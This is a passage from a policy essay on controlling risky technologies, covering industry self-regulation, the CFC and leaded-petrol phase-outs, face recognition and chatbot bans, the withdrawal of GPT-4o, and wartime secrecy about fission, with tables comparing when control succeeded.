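| Expected own loss (q × L) | $0.6 million | $5 million |
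| Total expected cost of lapsing | $0.65 million | $25 million |
| Cheaper choice | Lapse | Comply |

The chemical company saves $2 million a year by lapsing and risks only $650,000. Even if every lapse were detected, it would lose only $1.6 million, so the penalty would also have to exceed $1.4 million to change its decision. Certification made lapses easier to find but added little penalty, which may help explain why it had so little measurable effect.

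The inequality leaves out harm to anyone but the company. If an accident would cost neighbours and rival companies $1.5 billion, the lapse adds $3 million a year to their expected losses. Spending the $2 million would therefore be worthwhile for society as a whole, even though it isn't in the company's interest.

The nuclear company's expected penalty of $25 million consists of $5 million in higher insurance premiums and a one-in-ten chance of a closure costing $200 million. If the regulator could not close plants, the expected penalty would drop to $4 million. Adding the company's own expected loss of $5 million would bring the total to $9 million, less than half the cost of complying.

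Real nuclear operators have another reason to comply. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A careful operator therefore earns back some of what it spends on safety by avoiding shutdowns, even if it would never have had an accident.

Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents but not pollution. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

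Managers do not know these probabilities, and some care about more than money. In a study of 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care, some said the programme had changed how they thought about their work, and others said it had done little more than document what they already did. A programme without penalties will probably attract both kinds of company, and outsiders will struggle to tell them apart.

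### What an accident makes possible

Before a technology is deployed, people have to argue about harms that may never happen. After Bhopal, chemical companies knew which kind of accident they had to prevent and shared a strong interest in preventing it. Loke found in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that developers are more likely to govern themselves when a risk is prominent, the industry is small and the government looks ready to step in. An accident can both make the risk prominent and make the government look ready to step in.

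Barnett and King measured the shared interest by following share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cut their value by about 1.1%. The company at fault lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so after Bhopal its rivals lost roughly the same share of their value as it did.

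When an accident at one company hurts the whole industry, every company has a reason to want the others to be careful. Each has much less reason to be careful itself, because most of the loss from its own accident falls on its rivals. If 20 companies lose equal amounts after an accident at one of them, the company at fault bears only a twentieth of the damage.

After Responsible Care began, an accident at one company caused negligible losses in other companies' share value. Investors were calmer when the company at fault belonged to the programme, possibly because members had opened their plants to visitors and helped one another respond to emergencies. But non-members' shares were protected as much as members', so companies could benefit from a better reputation without joining. The industry's reputation recovered even though members were not cutting pollution any faster than other firms.

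### Signs that a promise is failing

A code is too vague if an inspector could not point to a breach of it. A promise of "ongoing reduction" fails this test, but a limit on releases per tonne of product would pass. Codes tend to become vague when the body that writes them has to keep all its members happy. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) found this problem at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for drilling and also lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". The nuclear industry leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

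Secret results are a warning sign only if they stay hidden from everyone who could act on them. INPO does not publish its ratings either, and the secrecy may help staff admit mistakes. But the chief executives see them, and INPO can take a serious problem to the NRC. During Responsible Care's first seven years, even the association's own board did not know which members were lagging.

Companies that leave an industry programme when others press them to improve do so because leaving costs less than complying. Expelling them does little good unless a customer, insurer or regulator then treats them differently. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, later concluded that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

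INPO now has a similar problem with companies that have not joined. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. This caution is reasonable because INPO's rules were developed around large conventional plants, but a company that waits until it is running reactors will have to change habits it has already formed.

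The NRC is planning fewer inspections of existing plants. Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but fear of the NRC may help keep that culture strong.

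## Banning or withdrawing a product in wide use

Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the 1930s, and the chemicals were entrenched by 1987, when governments agreed to set each country a limit in tonnes. Since 2010 no country has been allowed to make them, except for a few permitted uses. CFCs are the best reason to doubt that a moratorium is possible only before deployment.

### A warning about a gas in every kitchen

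CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, developed them in 1928 to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs went. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up over several years to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. There ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

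Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but some governments acted on the prediction, starting with spray cans, which accounted for more than half of American CFC use. Propane, butane and pump sprays could replace CFC aerosols at little or no extra cost. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

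The aerosol bans cut world production for a few years, but they did not cover other uses, and most countries had no ban. Sales for cooling, foam and electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s production was back near its earlier peak. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had wound down its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third.

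### A quota that shrinks

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original text of its main limits, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes as *Article 2*, required countries to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level and then halve them by 1998. Members soon replaced that schedule with a faster one, which UNEP's *Annex A* lists with the dates for developing countries.

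| Share of the starting level still allowed | Original 1987 schedule | Final schedule, developed countries | Final schedule, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | – | January 2005 |
| 25% | – | January 1994 | – |
| 15% | – | – | January 2007 |
| 0% | – | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The starting level was 1986 for developed countries and the average of 1995 to 1997 for developing ones.

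Members could speed up the cuts because they had agreed in advance how to do it. A two-thirds majority, which in 1987 also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, could tighten the limits on any chemical already covered. The new limits bound every member six months after formal notice, including those that had voted against them, and no parliament had to ratify them.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limited new supplies of ozone-depleting gases but did not restrict products people already owned. Its amended text excludes recycled gas from production figures and does not count gas inside a finished product such as a refrigerator. Nobody had to give up a working refrigerator or pay to convert it, which made the phase-out much easier to accept than a recall, but old equipment kept leaking for decades.

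Each chemical counted according to how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so a country could meet a 10-tonne cut by giving up 10 tonnes of CFC-11 or 12.5 tonnes of CFC-113. Each government could start with whichever was cheaper to replace.

The Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, about four years before the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators reached the market. Sceptics argue that the treaty succeeded because DuPont already had a substitute to sell. DuPont did come to support international limits in 1986, and it stood to gain if its rivals also had to give up CFCs. But it had only promising chemicals, and no reason to spend money developing them until governments made CFCs scarce. A government therefore needs a credible candidate for a substitute before it sets a quota, but it can leave companies to finish developing it.

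The United States also had an unusually strong interest in acting. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites a government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits. Few regulators can expect benefits so far above costs, so the treaty is a favorable case for judging what a late withdrawal can achieve.

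### Paying poorer countries and shutting out non-members

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but China and India expected to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person delay compliance by ten years. China and India still stayed out, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage and would now sell them the replacements.

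In June 1990 members agreed to set up a fund of up to $240 million for its first three years, $80 million of which depended on China and India joining. The fund pays only the extra cost of changing over. If a factory needs $1 million of new machinery anyway, and machinery for the safer chemical costs $1.3 million, the fund pays the $300,000 difference. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

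Members of the Montreal Protocol also put economic pressure on other countries to join. They had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The treaty's accounting rules also discouraged sales to non-members. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 10, and exports 20 to a member and 30 to a non-member. At first it could subtract all its exports, so its consumption was 60 tonnes. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so its consumption was 90 tonnes. A non-member could be exempted from the trade bans if it proved that it met the treaty's limits.

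The economist Scott Barrett argues that these bans worked mainly as a threat, since few countries wanted to be left outside once most of their trading partners had joined. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

The ten-year delay led to smuggling. In the mid-1990s CFCs were still legal to make in some countries and scarce in others, so smugglers sold them to Americans with old car air conditioners. In 1997 members agreed that every country would license its imports and exports.

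### Checking the air as well as the paperwork

Governments report their own CFC production, and scientists can check those reports by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least about half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been buying illegal supplies. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

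The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have dropped by about a third since their peak around 2000. The WMO expects the layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of this year. At its worst, the 2025 ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). A single year is weak evidence because the size of the hole varies from year to year.

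The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, but some of these chemicals leak out. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that such leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 members agreed to cut those too. Most developed countries must reduce them to 15% of their starting level by 2036.

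### Leaded petrol

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a lead compound prevented engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Five workers died from lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and the following year the seller suspended sales while a federal committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research into its product's safety.

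The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s because lead ruins catalytic converters, which new cars needed to clean their exhaust. From July 1974, large petrol stations had to offer unleaded fuel. Owners of old cars could keep buying leaded petrol, and demand for it shrank as those cars wore out.

The Environmental Protection Agency then lowered the permitted lead in each gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams in 1982 to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. Removing lead cost some refineries much more than others, so the agency let them trade lead credits. Suppose that, under the 1.1-gram limit, refinery A makes 100 million gallons at 0.8 grams and an older refinery, B, makes 50 million gallons at 1.7. A is 30 million grams under the limit and B is 30 million over, so B can buy A's credits. Together they use 165 million grams, the same as if each had met the limit.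 If removing a gram costs A one cent and B four, the trade saves $900,000.

More than half of refineries took part in the trading, which ended in 1987, and the agency estimated the real savings at about $250 million a year. The average American's blood lead had already fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as the amount of lead in petrol dropped.

*Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that the United States, China and India had all stopped using leaded petrol by 2002, when UNEP began a campaign to help the remaining countries do the same. By then, very few companies made the lead additive. One of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and plotting to bribe officials in Indonesia, in part to keep selling it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, used up its stock in July 2021. UNEP estimates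 that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Face recognition: three sellers stop and others carry on

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three American companies announced limits on selling face recognition to the police. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police use of its software for a year, to give Congress time to write rules, and in 2021 extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a national law existed. Congress considered several bills without passing one.

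These three companies were not the main suppliers to the police. The false match that led Detroit officers to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 came from another company's software. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, went on selling to police forces. In 2023 it told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches using its software. That year IBM won a British government contract that included face matching, which it said was consistent with its pledge.

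City and state bans were firmer because they bound the police, who were the buyers, but some did not last. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia's ban on its use by local police began in July 2021 and ended a year later. Both places reconsidered their bans at a time of concern about crime. San Francisco kept its 2019 ban, but officers avoided it by asking other police forces to run searches, according to the Washington Post. Even so, officers who have to ask a neighbouring force probably search less often than those who have the software themselves.

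### Blocks on chatbots

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority objected that the company had not told people how it used their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI added explanations of its data use, a form for opting out of having one's data used in training, and a question about users' ages. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

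The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people turned to tools to get round the block. The order hardly worked as a withdrawal, but it worked well as a way to get changes from OpenAI, which met most of the demands in four weeks.

Governments also lifted several later blocks within months. South Korea stopped new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy terms. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both restored access within about a month, after receiving promises of safeguards. Italy also blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but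 DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so people in Italy could still download and run them.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI can remove a model from ChatGPT much more easily than a government can, since the model runs on OpenAI's computers. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and withdrew several older models the same day, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted how unhappy people were to lose it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the model had helped with anxiety and depression. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within a week, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

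OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January, the company announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). By then it had made newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone, and only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, though that was still several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them built their own replacements. Developers could continue to use the model through OpenAI's paid API, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

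OpenAI did not present either retirement of GPT-4o as a safety measure, though by then families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. Users' attachment to the model was a cause for concern, and it also made the model hard to withdraw. A company that had to remove a model quickly for safety reasons would face the same protest without six months to prepare.

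### Generative AI in schools

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on school devices in December 2022, and New York City followed in January 2023. New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot by May, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

On 2 September 2026 both districts tried again. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, from the age of two up to eighth grade (about 14), according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school pupils can join supervised trials of five approved tools, some limited to 15 or 20 minutes a week. The rules exempt assistive tools for pupils with disabilities and let teachers use AI to plan lessons. A group of pupils, parents, teachers and experts will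 assess the results and publish recommendations.

The Los Angeles school district went further and blocked generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026) reports that software now blocks the tools on school laptops and tablets. The district told K-12 Dive that students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after some training.

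Neither district can control a pupil's own phone at home, and generative AI is hard to separate from ordinary software. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, notes that it now runs in translation and graphics tools and writes the summaries at the top of Google's results. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with those summaries, although they can hardly avoid seeing them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it a "lazy argument" to give up on a ban for this reason, and expects restrictions to push companies to remove the worst features. She has a point, because a school district is a very large customer. New York will review every technology product it uses and drop those not essential to learning, which gives suppliers a reason to offer versions without a chatbot.

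### The steps of a phase-out

CFCs and leaded petrol suggest a procedure for withdrawing a product that people already depend on.

1. **Find a substitute.** Start with the uses where one already exists, and look for a credible candidate for the rest.
2. **Count the producers.** Find out who makes the product and how much, because a limit needs a starting figure and a missing producer will take the sales that others give up.
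3. **Set a falling quota.** Limit new supply and let existing goods wear out. Fix the dates well ahead, and agree on a way to move them forward.
4. **Pay those who lose.** Cover the extra cost of changing over, or let those with high costs buy credits from those with low ones.
5. **Restrict trade with those outside.** Make sure that nobody can profit by refusing to join.
6. **Measure.** Use evidence that does not come from the producers.

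| Case | What happened | Steps it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| CFC aerosol bans, 1978 | Production recovered through other uses | Quota on all uses, restrictions on trade |
| Face recognition pauses, 2020 | Other companies supplied the police | Producers, quota, measurement |
| City and state bans on face recognition | Some cities and states loosened them; some police borrowed access | Substitute, restrictions on outside searches |
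| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | It ended after four weeks | Substitute, restrictions on ways round the block |
| School bans on ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Districts changed course within months | Control of other devices, measurement |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI reversed it within a week | A substitute that users accepted, gradual reduction |

None of these cases included every step, and the importance of each step varied from case to case. OpenAI did not need to count producers because it was the only one. Its first attempt failed because the withdrawal was not gradual, and it succeeded six months later, when use had already dwindled. The companies that paused face recognition could not have completed all the steps by themselves because they had no power over Clearview. A government could have covered the remaining suppliers by limiting what the police may buy.

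New York's new moratorium has better prospects than the city's first ban because it covers every tool instead of one brand, offers approved alternatives for older pupils and plans an assessment. But campaigners who welcomed the policy told Mills Rodrigo that it lacks measures for judging the tools. Unless the city says by the summer of 2027 what results would lead it to extend or end the moratorium, the decision will probably depend on which parents complain most.

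## Whether timing explains the results

Governments phased out CFCs and leaded petrol after both had been on sale for decades, so attempts to control a technology can succeed even when they start late. Starting early does not guarantee success either. The US government began trying to restrain encryption research in 1977, long before most people used encryption, and largely failed.

In the table, "early" means that someone tried to control the technology before ordinary customers could use it.

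| Case and year control began | Stage | Producers | Physical or copyable | Can outsiders see its use? | State power in reserve | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission research, 1939 | Early | A few laboratories | Copyable | Through papers | None | Screening of papers, 1940 | Private appeals, 1939 |
| Gene splicing in universities, 1974 | Early | A handful of laboratories | Physical | Through papers | Federal grants | Pause, then safety rules | Compliance in the insulin race |
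| Gene-splicing companies, 1976 | Early | A few start-ups | Physical | Partly | Local health law | Cambridge's licence | Federal bills |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Early | Many laboratories | Copyable | Hardly | Law in some countries | – | Call for a halt |
| Encryption, 1977 | Early | A few, later hundreds | Copyable | No | Export law | Open standards | Review of papers, Clipper chip, export limits |
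| Robotaxis, 2014 | Early | A few companies | Physical | Yes | State permits | Permits | – |
| Leaded petrol, 1974 | Late | Known refineries | Physical | Yes, by testing fuel | Pollution law | Falling limit | Earlier halt, 1925 |
| CFCs, 1978 | Late | A few large companies | Physical | Yes, in the air | Trade bans | Shrinking quota | Bans on spray cans alone |
| US nuclear plants, 1979 | Late | A few dozen operators | Physical | By inspectors | Regulator can close plants | Peer inspection | Inspections at Davis-Besse |
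| Chemical plants, 1989 | Late | Many | Physical | Partly | Little link to the code | Accident prevention | Pollution code |
| Drones, 2015 | Late | One dominant maker | Physical | Yes | Aviation law | Commercial pilot licence | Add-on transmitters |
| Social media feeds, 2018 | Late | A few companies | Software | Barely | EU fines | Ban on TikTok's reward scheme | Voluntary ranking changes |
| Face recognition, 2020 | Late | Several sellers | Software | Barely | City bans | Some city bans | Pauses by three sellers |
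| Chatbots, 2023 | Late | A few, plus open-weight models | Software | Partly | Privacy law | Short blocks to win changes | School bans |

Control broadly worked in four of the six early cases (both kinds of gene splicing, robotaxis, and fission at the second attempt) and in three of the eight late ones (leaded petrol, CFCs, and nuclear plants). Drones and chemical plants were partial successes at best.

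Whether the technology was physical predicts the outcome better than timing does. Control worked in six of the eight physical cases, but in only one of the six that consisted of software or published knowledge. If the seven successes had fallen among the fourteen cases at random, the early group would have done at least as well as it did about 30% of the time, and the physical group about 5% of the time. An early start still seems to help within each group. Among the physical cases, all three early ones succeeded, compared with three of the five late ones.

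These counts depend on some debatable choices. Embryo editing could be counted as physical because it needs a clinic and materials as well as a published method, and counting it that way raises the 5% to about 13%. Encryption was governed early if timing is measured from when sales began, but late if it is measured from the 1976 paper that made the central idea public.

### The fission secret

Many of the same physicists tried to keep fission results secret in 1939 and again about a year later. The first attempt failed and the second succeeded. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs both from letters and interviews.

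Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, began looking in 1933 for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and makes it release two more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries, and predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". He described Collingridge's dilemma 45 years before Collingridge did. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the elements he was then considering.

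In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium. Szilard had moved to New York, where he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it might kill them.

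Only one other group, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, was doing the same experiment. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that they might need to hold back results, and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

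The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. On 15 March German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

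Joliot's group replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but too late, because they mistakenly believed an American news release had already announced the discovery. The release described a different and harmless kind of neutron, which appears seconds after the atom splits. Szilard explained this, but Joliot still chose to publish. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. The group also needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power.

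Columbia then published too. On 22 April the French estimated that each split atom releases three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed after a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. German physicists later got the wrong result when they measured carbon's absorption, and gave up on it. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough.

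Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, proposed the arrangement that lasted. In June 1940 he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. A committee of physicists would judge the papers and pass the sensitive ones to a limited group, and the journals would eventually publish those with their original dates. That month two Berkeley scientists published a paper on the first step towards making plutonium, and the protests that followed helped Breit's case. Within weeks, American journals were printing only fission papers that the committee considered harmless. The government had no part in the arrangement, and the United States was still at peace.

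Breit succeeded partly because he had the Academy's support, whereas Szilard had been a newcomer with no job. The war had also stopped French, British and German scientists from publishing on fission, so Americans were less afraid of losing credit to a rival abroad. Nearly every important American physics paper also went through the *Physical Review*, so its editor could hold back most of them.

The later attempt worked better, but it could protect only unpublished results. It kept the carbon figure and the route to plutonium secret, but Joliot's papers were already in print. Because anyone can copy a published result, secrecy has to begin before publication, so each result has its own deadline.

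Secrecy also confirmed to Soviet physicists that fission had military importance. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, describe how the physicists noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review* and lobbied their own government harder as a result. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among these, Grace judges that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success, and Ord stresses that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project anyway. Even Weart says only that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

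### Rival explanations

Early attempts at control usually involve a few people who know one another, which makes agreement easier. It is therefore difficult to tell whether starting early helps in itself or only because few people are involved. Loke reviewed 20 possible cases of self-governance and examined six closely, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Loke found that self-governance was more likely when the field was small, the risk was prominent, a government might step in, and well-known scientists and gatekeepers gave their support. Four companies once controlled 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA, and large drug companies that bought from them pressed them to screen orders. Breit had support from both scientists and gatekeepers, while Szilard had little from either in early 1939. Loke's conditions explain why self-governance starts better than they explain why it lasts.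 Social media also has few companies, and several of them dropped their promises.

Control over money or materials explains more than timing does. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Of the four, only encryption lacked physical assets that a government could control. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all nuclear fuel that could be used in bombs, along with the related technical information. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, so the restrictions on information gained little time. Controls on material and equipment have worked better. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could.

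Vermeer also emphasises shared norms, and thinks encryption controls worked at first because the NSA had won over academics. But those academics gave up little by agreeing, since the NSA's reviews of their papers restricted almost nothing. The consensus broke down once export limits began to reduce American companies' sales. The agreement may therefore have been as much a result of low stakes as a cause of success.

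Vermeer's other theme is partnership between government and industry, and the Internet is the best example. The US government paid for the early networks and then handed them to private organisations. The Internet grew quickly, but the government gave up some influence over it. The engineers who write its technical standards later refused a US request to make lawful interception easier.

A promise seems more likely to last when others can see it being broken. Scientists detected illegal CFC production by measuring the air, but few people outside Facebook could tell when it changed how it ranked posts. Substitutes matter mainly once a technology is in wide use, because people don't yet depend on a technique that is still in the laboratory.

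Luck is harder to rule out. Gene splicing turned out to be much less dangerous than its inventors feared, which helps explain why regulators could relax the rules. It doesn't explain why scientists observed the pause in 1974, when nobody knew the danger was small. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds the case of particle accelerators, which a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. The experiments went ahead safely after experts studied the question, but that could reflect either a sound assessment or luck.

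The same article gives a reason why waiting can sometimes help. Regulators usually lose the first arguments over a familiar pollutant, but as its use grows, the harm becomes easier to prove and engineers show that cleaner methods work. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", the article notes, and cleaned them up afterwards. Waiting is acceptable only if the damage can heal and nobody can copy the technology beyond a regulator's reach in the meantime.

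Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by researchers is inadequate once a technology leaves the laboratory. Most of the voluntary efforts in the table fit this view. Facebook's ranking promises, the face recognition pauses and the chemical industry's pollution code did poorly, while the nuclear industry's inspections, which a regulator backed, lasted. But embryo editing shows that self-policing can also fail inside the laboratory, if nobody has the power to say no to a researcher. State power also has dangers. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how American officials used nuclear secrecy after the war to withhold information from the lawyers of scientists accused of disloyalty.

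### What fourteen famous cases can support

Vermeer chose technologies partly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI. Most of Loke's six cases come from biotechnology, and Loke calls the ratings used to select them highly subjective. Famous cases also tend to leave out dangerous ideas that scientists quietly dropped and products that companies abandoned before launch, because these are rarely documented.

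These studies also overlap. Four of them (Vermeer, Loke, Aidinoff and Kaiser, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*) discuss the recombinant DNA pause, so their agreement partly reflects a single event. Nobody can repeat the 1974 pause with a thousand laboratories, or reintroduce drones with registration required from the first day, to see whether the outcome would change. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and fourteen cases can cover at most fourteen of them.

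The evidence is good enough to suggest what to ask before choosing a tool, but not to give each answer a weight.

1. Has anyone already released enough for others to make a copy? If so, controls can protect only what comes next.
2. How many people could do this today, and how many in two years? A handful can make an agreement, but thousands need a law.
3. What do they need that somebody can refuse them? It may be money, material, a permit, a customer or a place in a journal.
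4. Would an outsider notice a breach? If not, a promise needs inspectors before it needs stronger wording.
5. What would users switch to? A ban without an acceptable substitute tends to be short or leaky.
6. What evidence would tighten, loosen or end the rule, and who would judge it? A rule made when little is known will need changing.

The matrix gives a rough guide to how each tool fares at four stages.

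| Tool | In the laboratory | First sales | Wide use | Freely copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Strong if laboratories are few and a funder backs it | Possible by legal order | Weak, though a shrinking quota can work | Fails |
| Norm | Strong among peers | Weakens as rivals race | Needs inspectors and penalties | Weak |
| Licence | Strong | Strong | Works where officials can see the activity | Reaches only large sellers |
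| Design rule | Cheap, but the right rule may be unknown | Strong | Strong if the maker can update every copy | Reaches only new official versions |
| Withdrawal | Easy | Quick | Slow, and needs a substitute | Removes only the official source |
| Input control | Strong | Strong | Works while suppliers are few | Works only if copies need something scarce |
| Liability | Weak, because there are few victims | Grows with evidence | Strong | Weak unless victims can find the maker |

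Norms and moratoriums lose much of their force as soon as companies compete for sales. Licences and design rules can last well into a technology's wide use. Many cells in the table rest on one or two cases, and the last column relies heavily on the example of encryption.

### Robotaxis: permits from the first test

Vermeer suggests studying self-driving cars as another case. Since 2014 California has required companies to get a permit before testing the cars on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles now issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public.

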